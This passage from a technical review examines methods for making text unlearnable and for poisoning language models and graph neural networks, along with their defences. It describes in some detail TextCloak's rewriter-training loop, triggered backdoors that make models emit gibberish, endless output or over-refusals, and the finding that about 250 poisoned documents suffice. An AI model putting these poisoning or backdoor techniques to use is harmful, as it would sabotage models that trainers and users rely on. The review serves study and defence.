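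The comparison with the older word substitutions is less informative. The substitutions take so long to compute that Java and colleagues applied them to only 3,200 of 96,000 AG-News articles and 500 of 22,500 IMDb reviews. Image methods also do very little when such a small share of the data is modified, so the substitutions' near-zero effect on these two datasets doesn't show that RegText is the better method.

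A trainer could find the inserted words by counting, as with label hints, and deleting them would restore nearly all of the original text. Java and colleagues didn't test this, but they did test augmentation, which replaced words with synonyms and added spelling mistakes. With augmentation, the basic Llama model gained 18.5 points from the altered Polarity data, compared with 12.5 without it.

Java and colleagues also put a few clean examples in the prompt at test time. Four examples greatly improved the original Llama model, raising its Polarity score to 58.8. The model fine-tuned on RegText data scored 16.5 points lower with the same examples. They take this as evidence that the protection is robust, but they don't include a model fine-tuned on clean data and given the same prompts. The original model's score is more useful to the trainer, because it is only about six points below the score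 after clean fine-tuning and required just four clean examples and no training.

### Disclaimer Injection

A different approach uses the safety training that most chat models receive. Zhang and Sun's *Rendering Data Unlearnable by Exploiting LLM Alignment Mechanisms* (ACL 2026) starts from the observation that large models can often work out what a damaged text means, so changing the surface of the text may annoy human readers more than it hinders the model.

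Disclaimer Injection adds short, disclaimer-like sentences. They are harmless to a reader but resemble text that safety training has taught the model to treat with caution. They are meant to make the model process the example as a possible risk and learn little about the task. Because the sentences relate to that earlier training, they don't need to predict a class label, so the method could in principle work on open-ended answers.

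Zhang and Sun compared the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes, with and without the disclaimer. They identify some layers as alignment-related, meaning that these layers respond differently to inputs that trigger caution than to ordinary task inputs. The model processed ordinary training data as benign, but with the injected sentences, activity in the alignment-related layers persisted. Zhang and Sun call this "alignment hijacking" and argue that safety signals take up capacity that the model would otherwise have used to learn the task.

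Disclaimer Injection reduced performance by more than 35%, compared with about 1% for two older ways of altering text, BAE and Seq2Sick. Both were designed to attack trained models at test time, so they are weak baselines for unlearnable data. A neutral sentence of the same length, inserted in the same place, would be a better baseline because it would separate the effect of the disclaimer's content from the effect of inserting any text.

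The layer analysis fits the proposed mechanism but doesn't establish it. Cautious-sounding text would probably activate those layers whether or not that activity stopped the model from learning. A stronger test would suppress the activity during fine-tuning and check whether learning recovered. Interpreting the size of the drop also requires the model's score before fine-tuning. If the model merely failed to learn, its score should stay near that starting point, whereas a fall well below it would mean fine-tuning had made the model cautious or confused even on clean inputs.

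The trainer has some fairly simple countermeasures. If many texts carry the same or similar disclaimers, a search for repeated sentences should find them, and deleting them leaves the rest of the text intact. The trainer could also start from a base model that has had no safety training, which should be much harder to protect against if the proposed mechanism is right.

### TextCloak

TextCloak, from a July 2026 preprint by Zhao and colleagues, trains one language model to rewrite text so that another learns poorly from it. It rewrites only the instruction or question, leaving the answer and any multiple-choice options unchanged. The data owner needs an open model as a surrogate and a small set of clean examples for testing.

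1. Take a batch of clean questions and answers. The rewriter, which starts out as Llama-3-8B, produces four alternative versions of the whole batch. Its instructions ask for subtle reasoning cues and changes of framing that a model might use as shortcuts, without giving away the answers.
2. For each version, start from the same copy of the surrogate, Qwen3-8B, and fine-tune it with LoRA for one step on that version. Then measure the surrogate's loss on a few clean examples from outside the batch, usually eight.
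3. Give each version a reward that rises with the clean loss and falls if the rewriting has lost too much meaning or fluency.
4. Adjust the rewriter to make versions with above-average rewards more likely, and repeat with a new batch.

Leaving out a term that is the same for all four versions, the reward is

$$r = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \min(S_{\text{sem}}-0.9,\;0) + \min(S_{\text{nat}}-0.9,\;0)$$

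The semantic score $S_{\text{sem}}$ is the cosine similarity between vectors that represent the original and rewritten texts. The naturalness score $S_{\text{nat}}$ compares how predictable the two texts are to GPT-2, a small, older language model, and equals 1 if the rewritten text is at least as predictable as the original. Neither score affects the reward while it stays above 0.9.

Zhao and colleagues describe these as constraints, but they work more like penalties, which a high enough clean loss can outweigh. Suppose one version produces a clean loss of 1.45 with a similarity of 0.80, another produces a loss of 1.30 with a similarity of 0.95, and both read naturally. The first is penalized by 0.10 but still scores higher, 1.35 to 1.30. In practice, similarity averaged 0.95 across the finished datasets, so the rewriter didn't sacrifice much similarity for a higher loss.

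The fourth step uses group-relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that compares each version's reward with those of the others in the same batch. It converts the reward $r_k$ into an advantage, $\hat{A}_k = (r_k - \bar{r})/\sigma$, where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards. The owner needs reinforcement learning because choosing words is a discrete step, so no gradient passes through it from the surrogate's loss to the rewriter.

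Unlike error-minimising noise, this loop directly measures loss on clean data, which is what the poisoner cares about, so in that respect it is closer to the original bilevel problem. However, it replaces a full training run with a single step, and its test is noisy because it uses only eight examples. Dividing by $\sigma$ also gives small random differences full weight when the four versions are about equally harmful.

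Training the rewriter took about 1.5 to 20 hours on one data-centre graphics card, depending on the dataset, and it then rewrote each example in under two seconds. An organisation with a large collection of questions could do this, but someone who posts one message at a time couldn't easily build the training and test sets that the loop requires.

The rewritten text reads well. Zhao and colleagues asked three people and three language models to rate 20 examples from each dataset on a three-point scale. Across all judges, the rewritten text averaged 2.94 for fluency and 2.91 for usefulness, compared with 2.93 and 2.99 for the originals. In one example, the rewriter added the phrase "After locating the other endpoint" to a geometry problem. A model might learn to rely on such cues about how to proceed and then do worse on problems without them.

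### What the trainer gained or lost

The main experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on six datasets, including MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects with up to ten options), RACE (reading comprehension), HumanEval (programming) and MedQA (medical exam questions). The scores are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | TextCloak fine-tuning | TextCloak compared with before |
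|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 78.7 | 91.9 | 37.7 | −41.0 |
| MATH | 20.7 | 38.5 | 34.5 | +13.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.3 | 49.1 | 39.9 | +3.6 |
| RACE | 76.6 | 89.3 | 83.8 | +7.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.0 | 80.2 | 72.9 | −1.1 |
| MedQA | 63.6 | 67.3 | 41.2 | −22.4 |
| Average | 58.3 | 69.4 | 51.7 | −6.6 |

Compared with clean fine-tuning, TextCloak lowered the average by 17.7 points. The most effective alternative, a control that appended five random tokens to each question, lowered it by 2.7 points. Older methods had smaller effects, including RegText (1.8 points) and text triggers originally made for image-text data (1.8 and 2.3 points).

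The drop varies widely by dataset, with ARC-Challenge and MedQA accounting for about three-quarters of the total. On those two, training on the unlearnable text made the model much worse than it was before training. On MATH, training still added 13.8 points, compared with 17.8 for clean data, and on RACE it added 7.2, compared with 12.7. The remaining gain on MMLU-Pro is smaller than the 5.9-point standard deviation between runs. The HumanEval result is too uncertain to interpret because the test set has only 32 problems, each worth about three points.

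These numbers come from a setting that favours the owner, since Qwen3-8B was both the surrogate and the model tested. TextCloak had a much smaller effect on the ARC-Challenge scores of some other models. Qwen3-14B scored 92.0 after clean fine-tuning and 81.1 with TextCloak, which is still above its 78.8 before fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.2 to 59.7 with TextCloak, but appending random tokens instead lowered its score to 51.2.

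Across four other models on each of the six datasets, TextCloak produced the lowest score in 19 of 24 cases and tied for the lowest in one. This is good evidence that it transfers better than the older methods. But in 14 of the 24 cases, the model still scored higher after fine-tuning than before.

### Lost ability or a broken answer format

A model can score low on these tests because it can no longer answer correctly, or because it gives the correct answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't accept. Zhao and colleagues report scores without separating these two failures, and several of their results suggest that answer format greatly affects them.

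Before fine-tuning, Microsoft's open model Phi-4 scored 18.6% on ARC-Challenge and 17.5% on MedQA. Both tests have four answer options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Lack of knowledge alone is unlikely to put a model below chance, so Phi-4 probably gave many answers in the wrong form. Fine-tuning on clean text raised its ARC-Challenge score to 64.9%, while fine-tuning on text protected by TextCloak left it at 19.0%. TextCloak may have kept the model from learning the expected answer format, with little effect on what it knew.

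The control with random tokens supports the same conclusion. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B scored 44.5% before fine-tuning and 55.6% after clean fine-tuning. It scored 16.5% when the training data was protected with TextCloak, and only 12.3% when each training question ended with five random tokens. It seems unlikely that a few meaningless tokens erased what the model knew about so many subjects. By contrast, Phi-4 scored much higher on MMLU-Pro after fine-tuning on text with the older word substitutions (46.6%) than after clean fine-tuning (26.3%).

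In an ablation, Zhao and colleagues removed the reward's penalties for lost meaning and fluency, and the rewriter produced text whose average similarity to the original was only 0.12. Qwen3-8B trained on this text still reached 89.6% on ARC-Challenge and 37.6% on MATH, nearly as high as with clean data. The questions had lost most of their meaning, yet training on them gave about 95% of the usual gain on MATH. What the model learns from these training sets is therefore probably mostly how to answer, for example by giving only the final result, rather than mathematics or science.

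If so, the gains in the table above also come mostly from learning the format. A model that gains 13.8 points from fine-tuning on MATH may have learned little from the protected problems except the expected style of answer. Owners of private medical notes or paid course material would want to know whether the model had learned the content, which these tests hardly measure.

The same ablation makes it less clear why TextCloak works. When Zhao and colleagues removed the reward for damaging the surrogate but kept the two penalties, the MedQA score was 47.0%, compared with 41.2% for the full method and 67.3% for clean data. Most of the drop on MedQA therefore occurred without that reward. The reward mattered more on ARC-Challenge, where removing it raised the score from 42.7% to 74.4%. On MATH, removing it changed the score by 0.8 points, less than the usual variation between runs.

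The damage also varied with the fine-tuning method. It was greatest with soft-prompt tuning, which freezes all the model's weights and only learns a set of vectors to put in front of each input. It was smaller with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Since soft-prompt tuning leaves the weights unchanged, the model can't have lost any knowledge, so the learned vectors must be steering it towards bad answers.

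None of this rules out a real loss of ability in some cases. Measuring the share of answers that the scoring program couldn't read, and the probability the model gives each option when it has to choose one, would help settle the question. If the right option still had the highest probability, the trainer could recover the ability by changing how the model is asked to answer.

### Paraphrasing, dilution and other replies

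Zhao and colleagues tested several countermeasures on the protected text. The simplest were changing all letters to lower case, removing punctuation and stripping extra spaces. They also tried paraphrasing the text and adversarial training. Adversarial training helped the trainer most and removing punctuation helped least, but the researchers conclude that the protection largely held against every countermeasure.

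Paraphrasing is the closest equivalent to the purification that works so well on images, but an ordinary paraphrase may preserve TextCloak's cues because they read like part of the question. A trainer who knew the method could ask a language model to reduce each question to its bare facts and remove any advice on how to solve it. This would be a harder test for TextCloak, but it might also reduce the trained model's accuracy, since rewriting alone can do damage. When Zhao and colleagues used the rewriter before training it, with the same instructions to add cues, Qwen3-8B's score on ARC-Challenge fell from 91.9% to 81.8%.

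The results on mixing in clean text are the most surprising. With unlearnable images, a modest share of clean data usually restores much of the accuracy. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, only 20% of them protected. The rest were clean questions, taken from a similar dataset in one experiment and from the same dataset in a second.

| Protected data | Clean data in the mixture | Score with no protected data (%) | Score with 20% protected (%) |
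|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Similar dataset | 91.2 | 40.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | Same dataset | 91.7 | 49.2 |
| MedQA | Similar dataset | 62.7 | 32.0 |
| MedQA | Same dataset | 63.9 | 31.3 |

If this result holds up, the protected examples are useless for training and also undermine what the model learns from other data. About 200 of them overrode what the model would have learned from 800 clean ones and pushed its score far below what it was before fine-tuning. That would make TextCloak useful to an outside attacker who controls a fifth of the training data, as well as to a data owner. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use it to damage models whose trainers have every right to the data.

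This experiment covered only ARC-Challenge and MedQA, though, the two datasets on which TextCloak had done by far the most damage. MATH and RACE would have been better tests of whether a small share of protected data can do harm in general. On MedQA, the model also scored lower with 20% protected data than with fully protected data in the main experiment, where it scored 41.2%. The two experiments used slightly different amounts of data, but this result suggests that the scores vary a lot for reasons other than the share of protected data.

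An effect this strong would also be easy to notice. A trainer with a few hundred clean test questions would see that fine-tuning had made the model worse. Training loss wouldn't reveal this, since a model can fit shortcuts very well. In the RegText experiments, GPT-4o-mini's training loss even fell faster on the altered data than on clean data. Once trainers noticed the damage, they could fine-tune with and without each source of data and drop the source that caused it, much as Nelson and colleagues checked suspect emails for a spam filter. Cases like MATH are harder to catch because the model still improves, only by less than it should have.

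No independent group seems to have replicated the TextCloak results by early October 2026. Zhao and colleagues did not compare TextCloak with Disclaimer Injection, the other method designed for large language models. Their test of RegText is the closest to independent evidence on any of the three methods, but it used reasoning, mathematics and programming tasks, and RegText was built for classification. Their code is online, and training the rewriter for ARC-Challenge, where they report their largest result, took about two and a half hours on a single GPU, so that result should be one of the quickest to check.

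## Poisoned text that makes a language model produce unusable output

Unlike an owner who uses TextCloak, an outside attacker can usually slip only a few bad samples into a corpus that someone else is collecting. Researchers have mainly studied two ways such samples could make a language model useless. The model may give meaningless output, such as random tokens or a single character. Or it may keep generating text until it reaches a length limit, which wastes computing power and can slow the service for other users. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu et al. (2023) produced a related failure, over-refusal, by poisoning a small fraction of a model's training data.

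Most of these attacks are backdoors that affect availability. The output becomes unusable only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase, so the model's general accuracy doesn't fall. Their success is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could make the model unusable for everyone.

The wider literature has the same focus. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) lists "clean performance" among the standard measures of an attack. A poisoned model should perform about as well as the original on clean data so that nobody becomes suspicious, whereas an availability attack aims to make the model perform worse on that data.

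### Meaningless answers after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it can follow instructions for new ones. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined whether poisoning some tasks would affect others. They trained open models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on 756 tasks and tested them on 119 tasks from categories absent from the training data. Between 2 and 72 of the training tasks contained poisoned examples, usually 5 to 20 per task, which paired a trigger phrase with a useless answer.

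The poison spread. When a test prompt contained the trigger, the poisoned model's answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for a clean model. The more effective of two kinds of useless answer lowered scores by 39.3 points on average. A clean model also lost about 8 points on these prompts, because inserting a new name into a text can make the reference answer wrong. Without the trigger, the poisoned model scored 47.4, slightly above the clean model's 46.2.

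The number of tasks poisoned mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. Wan and colleagues kept the number of examples at 756 and varied how many tasks they were spread over. With two tasks, the drop was 10.6 points, hardly more than for a clean model. With 18 tasks, it ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points between training runs, and with 36 it was consistently between 42.9 and 46.0. An attacker who can contribute to only one or two datasets would probably achieve little.

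The attack that makes models give useless answers was less effective on larger models, causing a drop of 36.9 points for the smallest model and 25.0 for the largest. The paper is often associated with the finding that larger models are easier to poison, but that finding comes from a different attack in the paper, which made models classify any text containing the trigger as positive.

### Answers that don't stop

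In 2024, asking a chatbot for a very long output, such as a word repeated thousands of times, didn't work well as a way to waste its provider's computing power. Gao, Pang and colleagues gave seven models 125 such requests in their October 2024 preprint, *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*. The models refused or stopped early, and their answers averaged under 2,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues suspected that a model rarely writes more than the longest answer in its fine-tuning data, so they added one very long answer to that data.

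Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which required at least ten examples. They supplied nine clean examples and one poisoned one, and the training cost less than a dollar. On 100 requests for repetition, GPT-4o's average output rose from 488.9 tokens to 16,384, the maximum the service allowed. GPT-4o mini's rose from 584.2 to the same maximum. When they shortened the poisoned answer, the outputs also got shorter, which supports their explanation.

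This experiment had no planted trigger, but only requests for repetition produced the long outputs. On two sets of ordinary prompts, GPT-4o's quality scores stayed at 9.4 and 9.3 out of 10, and its answers were no longer than before. Requests for repetition therefore worked much like a trigger, except that a user could make one without intending to cause long outputs.

"A single poisoned sample" also sounds more alarming than it should, since that sample was a tenth of the training data. The experiment doesn't show what one long answer would do among thousands of normal ones. Gao and colleagues describe an attacker who fine-tunes the model, releases it to the public and then sends it the wasteful requests. This is a realistic way to run up someone else's computing bill, but a lower limit on output length would greatly reduce the damage.

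Their other experiments did use a planted trigger. They poisoned 1% of the fine-tuning data for four open models, which then gave normal answers to ordinary prompts and very long ones to prompts with the trigger. Changing only the data produced outputs averaging roughly 3,000 to 9,700 tokens, depending on the model and the method. Reaching averages of 13,000 or more also required changing the training procedure, which only someone who trains and publishes the model can do. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning, to distinguish it from data poisoning.

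Gao and colleagues also tested agents, models that act by running code or using other software. Agents that wrote programs, operated a computer or shopped online got stuck in at least 90% of tests with the trigger and in none without it. The attack needed 1% poisoned data for the programming agents, while the tests on the other two used 20%.

### Why the number of documents matters

Large language models first learn from a huge corpus, mostly collected from the web, in a stage called pretraining. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of that corpus. For a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that share is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If the attacker always needed a fixed share, larger corpora would offer some protection, because the attacker would have to poison more documents.

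In the October 2025 preprint *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, the standard amount, so the largest models received more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger.

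The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the models' text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and they judged that a rise of 50 meant noticeably broken text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens at the standard amount of data, and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

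The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a different goal, obeying harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

One person could poison a few hundred web pages. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining corpus. That is more than a thousand times the share that Souly and colleagues needed for their largest model. If the number of poisoned documents required stays constant, larger corpora also help the attacker because they draw on more sources that someone could tamper with.

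All of these attacks used triggers, though, which is probably why the poisoned share of the training data matters so little. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to change the model's response to it. An attack on ordinary prompts would be counteracted by every clean example of how to answer them, and would probably weaken as unlearnable images do in mixed data. The near-constant count therefore isn't evidence that 250 documents could lower a large model's general performance. Testing TextCloak with 200 protected examples among 100,000 clean ones, rather than among 800, would be more informative about that.

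The experiments also stop at 13 billion weights, and only the two smallest model sizes were trained on more than one amount of data. More complicated behaviour may need more poison. Souly and colleagues left data filtering to later work. Filtering could matter a lot here, since long stretches of gibberish are probably among the easier things to catch.

It is also unclear whether the effect would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues report in an appendix that their pretraining attacks did not survive later training, but they caution that they tested smaller models and a simpler procedure than developers use. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* had found that gibberish backdoors survived in models with up to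 7 billion weights.

### Filtering or rewriting the training data

Poisoned examples often have a high training loss at first, because their answers are unusual. Wan and colleagues used this to filter the data for their positive-classification attack. After two passes through the data, removing the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss removed half of the poison. Retraining on the rest reduced the attack's success to 35.2%, from about 93% in their standard run, and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3 points. The filtering had to happen early, because after six passes the model had learned the poison too, and removing half of it would have required discarding 53.2% of the data. Stopping training after two passes reduced the attack's success to 21.4% and lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. They didn't report either test for the attack that produces useless answers.

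Another option is to have a language model rewrite every example before training. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, a May 2026 preprint, Halloran and Bhatt gave the rewriter three similar examples from a trusted dataset as a guide to safe phrasing. They tested this on five backdoors that make a model obey harmful requests, using four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Half of the 800 training examples were poisoned. The table shows the average share of triggered requests that the models did not refuse, and the total time for one of the attacks on the 8-billion-weight model.

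| Defence | Attack success (%) | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 4.7 |
| Rewriting with trusted examples | 30.7 | 6.5 |
| Rewriting without examples | 40.2 | 5.3 |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0 | 6.4 |
| CleanGen (filters tokens as the model writes) | 49.0 | 33.7 |
| CROW (changes the training procedure) | 68.6 | 9.2 |

Rewriting clean training data in this way hardly changed the models' average benchmark scores, or raised them slightly. The method also helped against poison with no trigger. When 2% of the training data taught models to obey harmful requests in general, they complied with 69% of such requests on average. Rewriting the data reduced this to 31%, while plain paraphrasing reduced it only to 62%.

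Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that trusted examples make safe output more likely. Suppose the rewriter is in either a benign state $B$ or a malicious state $M$. Adding trusted examples $b$ to its context multiplies the odds of the benign state:

$$\frac{p(B \mid \text{context with } b)}{p(M \mid \text{context with } b)} = \frac{p(b \mid B)}{p(b \mid M)} \cdot \frac{p(B \mid \text{context without } b)}{p(M \mid \text{context without } b)}$$

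The proof assumes that the first ratio on the right is greater than 1, which is close to assuming the conclusion. It also does not show how large the benefit is, so the support for the method comes from the experiments.

None of those experiments covered gibberish or endless output. The rewriter's instructions were to remove harmful content, and a meaningless answer isn't harmful in that sense. However, Halloran and Bhatt limited each rewrite to 256 tokens. If the trainer applied that limit to answers, it would probably stop Gao and colleagues' attack, which depends on one very long answer, but so would a simple length check. Rewriting 800 examples took about a minute, and rewriting a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens would be a far larger job.

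### Guarantees by voting

A filter or rewriter may fail against an attack that its designers didn't test. A certified defence instead proves that no change to a given number of training examples can alter a particular output. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, preprint, February 2026) extended an existing method of this kind from classifiers to generated text.

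The trainer splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every token. A poisoned example can corrupt only the model trained on its part. In the worst case, it moves one vote from the winning token to the runner-up and so narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up $V_2$, the result is safe against $k$ altered examples whenever

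$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1$$

Ghitu and Wicker call this guarantee stability, because it rules out any change to the output. They also define a weaker guarantee, validity, which rules out only a specified harmful output. Suppose 20 models cast 10 votes for one token, 8 for a second and 2 for a harmful third. A single altered example could switch one vote and tie the first two tokens, so the output isn't stable. But the attacker would have to switch at least five votes to tie the harmful token for first place.

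The results were stronger for validity. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts, trained a small model on each, and had the models vote on which tool to call. For the median test request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a wrong tool. The voting models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. Running all 500 in turn on one graphics card took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3, although running them in parallel would avoid most of the delay.

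Unusable output is harder to rule out because gibberish can take countless forms, and no list of forbidden outputs would cover them. The trainer would need a guarantee of stability, meaning that poisoning leaves the output unchanged. With 20 models trained on human preferences between answers, the best method certified only about the first eight tokens against one altered example, and about one token against nine. A guarantee that an answer will end properly would have to extend to its last token.

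Voting may protect better in practice than it is guaranteed to. Against a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, it reduced the highest success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. Ghitu and Wicker still list triggered backdoors as an open problem. The guarantees also require much more computation at the scale that Souly and colleagues studied. By the formula above, ruling out any change from 250 poisoned documents takes at least 501 models, even if they all agree. Ghitu and Wicker could fine-tune 500 small models in under two hours on one graphics card, but pretraining that many large ones would be impractical.

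## Attacks that change a graph's edges, labels or nodes

Poisoning research on graphs has focused more on lowering accuracy across all ordinary inputs than on triggers. Attacks are usually tested on a single graph. A standard example is Cora-ML, which has 2,810 scientific papers as its nodes, 7,981 citation links as its edges and seven topics as its classes. Each paper's features are numbers that record the words it uses. The trainer knows the topics of a small share of the papers and trains a graph neural network (GNN) to predict the rest, a task called node classification.

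### How one edge affects many nodes

The graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type of GNN, represents each node by a vector, which starts out as the node's features. One layer computes a new vector for node $v$:

$$h_v' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v d_u}}\; h_u W\Big)$$

$N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of node $v$, $d_v$ is the number of neighbours plus one, $W$ holds the weights the trainer learns, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Most experiments use two layers, so a prediction depends on nodes up to two edges away.

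Without $W$ and $\sigma$, the layer is close to a plain average over a node and its neighbours. Suppose a node and its only neighbour both have the value +1, and a positive average means the correct class. If the poisoner adds edges to three nodes with the value −1, the average becomes $(2-3)/5 = -0.2$ and the model misclassifies the node. A node with ten neighbours of value +1 needs twelve such edges, because $(11-12)/23 \approx -0.04$. Nodes with few edges are therefore the easiest to attack. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) names them as typical targets, along with nodes that don't resemble their neighbours.

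Deleting edges has much less effect in this example. If the poisoner deletes the edge between the first node and its only neighbour, the node still has its own value of +1.

The damage also spreads to neighbouring nodes. If the like neighbour has no other edges, a second round of averaging lowers its value from 1 to $(1-0.2)/2 = 0.4$, although its own edges haven't changed. Because the effect of each edge depends on the others, a graph poisoner can't treat each node separately, as an image poisoner can treat each photograph.

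### Harm in training and harm at prediction

Training on Cora-ML is normally transductive, meaning that the training graph already contains the test nodes, with their features and edges but without their labels. A poisoner who changes the graph before training therefore changes the test inputs too. Even a model with perfect weights would have to make its predictions from the altered graph. In the image experiments, by contrast, the test images stayed clean.

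In inductive training, the test nodes join the graph only after training. *Poisoning × Evasion* (Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann, 2023) compared the two settings using attacks that could change up to 5% of the edges. The table shows the accuracy (%) of a GCN when the attack changed edges before training and when it changed them only after training.

| Dataset and setting | Clean | Changed before training | Changed after training |
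|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, transductive | 78 | 46 | 41 |
| Cora, inductive | 75 | 68 | 42 |
| Citeseer, transductive | 68 | 40 | 41 |
| Citeseer, inductive | 67 | 62 | 41 |

Poisoning caused a 32-point drop on transductive Cora but only a 7-point drop on inductive Cora. Part of this gap probably arises because a poisoner who can't see the test nodes can't target them. The gap also depends on the network. A GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, still dropped 16 points on inductive Cora. Even so, a large drop in a transductive test is clearly weak evidence that the poisoned model would do badly on new nodes.

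### The meta-gradient attack

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, presented what they describe as the first poisoning attack on a GNN's accuracy across a whole graph. Their poisoner sees the features, the edges and the labels of the training nodes, but doesn't know which model the trainer will use. The goal has the same bilevel form as for images:

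$$\max_{\hat A \in \Phi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat A, X)\big) \quad \text{s.t.} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat A, X)\big)$$

The matrix $\hat A$ describes the altered graph, with a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge and a 0 otherwise. $X$ holds the features, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on the labelled nodes. The poisoner doesn't know the true labels of the other nodes, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$ is the loss against labels that a surrogate predicted from the clean graph.

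The set $\Phi$ contains the graphs that the poisoner may produce. The number of changed edges must stay within the budget, and no node may lose its last edge. The degree distribution, meaning how many nodes have one edge, two edges and so on, must also stay close to the original. This rule comes from *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018) and serves the same purpose as the limit on pixel changes in image attacks, since nobody can judge by eye whether a graph looks normal. Zügner and Günnemann found that the rule hardly reduced the damage.

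Unlike most image poisoners, Zügner and Günnemann could differentiate through the full training process, because their surrogate is tiny. It is a two-layer GCN without the function $\sigma$, which leaves a single weight matrix with about 20,000 entries on Cora-ML. The attack has five steps:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and use it to predict the missing labels.
2. Give the surrogate new random weights and train it for 100 steps on the current graph.
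3. Compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$ and differentiate it back through all 100 steps, down to each entry of the matrix. The result is the meta-gradient.
4. Score every pair of nodes, and flip the pair with the highest score that $\Phi$ allows. Flipping adds an edge if there is none and removes it if there is one.
5. Return to the second step until the budget is used up.

The third step has to follow how the weights themselves depend on the graph. With a learning rate of $\alpha$, this dependence builds up at each training step:

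$$\nabla_A \theta_{t+1} = \nabla_A \theta_t - \alpha\, \nabla_A \nabla_{\theta_t} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A,X)\big)$$

In a toy model, adding one edge to a labelled node can raise the loss on an unlabelled node elsewhere in the graph, even though nothing near the unlabelled node changes. The model averages a node's value with those of its neighbours, then multiplies the average $x$ by a single weight $w$, which starts at 0. The labelled node has the value +1, no neighbours and a correct output of 1, so one training step on the loss $\tfrac12(wx-1)^2$ with a learning rate of 0.5 gives $w = 0.5x = 0.5$. The unlabelled node also has an average of 1 and a correct output of 1, so its loss is $\tfrac12(0.5-1)^2 = 0.125$. If the poisoner joins the labelled node to a node with the value −1, the labelled node's average falls to 0, $w$ stays at 0, and the unlabelled node's loss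 rises to 0.5.

To get a gradient, the poisoner treats the new edge as a number $a$ between 0 and 1, which gives $x = (1-a)/(1+a)$. The derivative of the unlabelled node's loss at $a=0$ is 0.5. If the poisoner held the trained weight fixed, the derivative would be zero and the edge would look harmless.

The score in the fourth step is

$$S(u,v) = \nabla_{a_{uv}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}} \cdot (1 - 2a_{uv})$$

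where $a_{uv}$ is the matrix entry for the pair. The second factor is 1 for a pair without an edge and −1 for a pair with one. A missing edge with a meta-gradient of 0.3 scores 0.3. An existing edge with a meta-gradient of −0.5 scores 0.5, because removing it should raise the loss.

### What the attack achieved in 2019

Zügner and Günnemann gave the trainer labels for 10% of the nodes and let the poisoner change 5% of the edges. The table shows the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN then misclassified.

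| Change to the graph | Cora-ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| DICE (random edges added between classes and removed within them) | 18.0 | 28.9 |
| Gradient with the trained weights held fixed | 17.2 | 28.3 |
| Meta-gradient | 24.5 | 34.6 |

Ignoring the training process made the attack nearly useless, as in the toy model. The meta-gradient attack also transferred to column networks, a different kind of GNN, where errors rose from 17.3% to 20.3% on Cora-ML and from 28.3% to 32.2% on Citeseer. Changing 1% of the edges had almost no effect on the GCN, but changing 10% raised errors to 34.5% and 38.6%.

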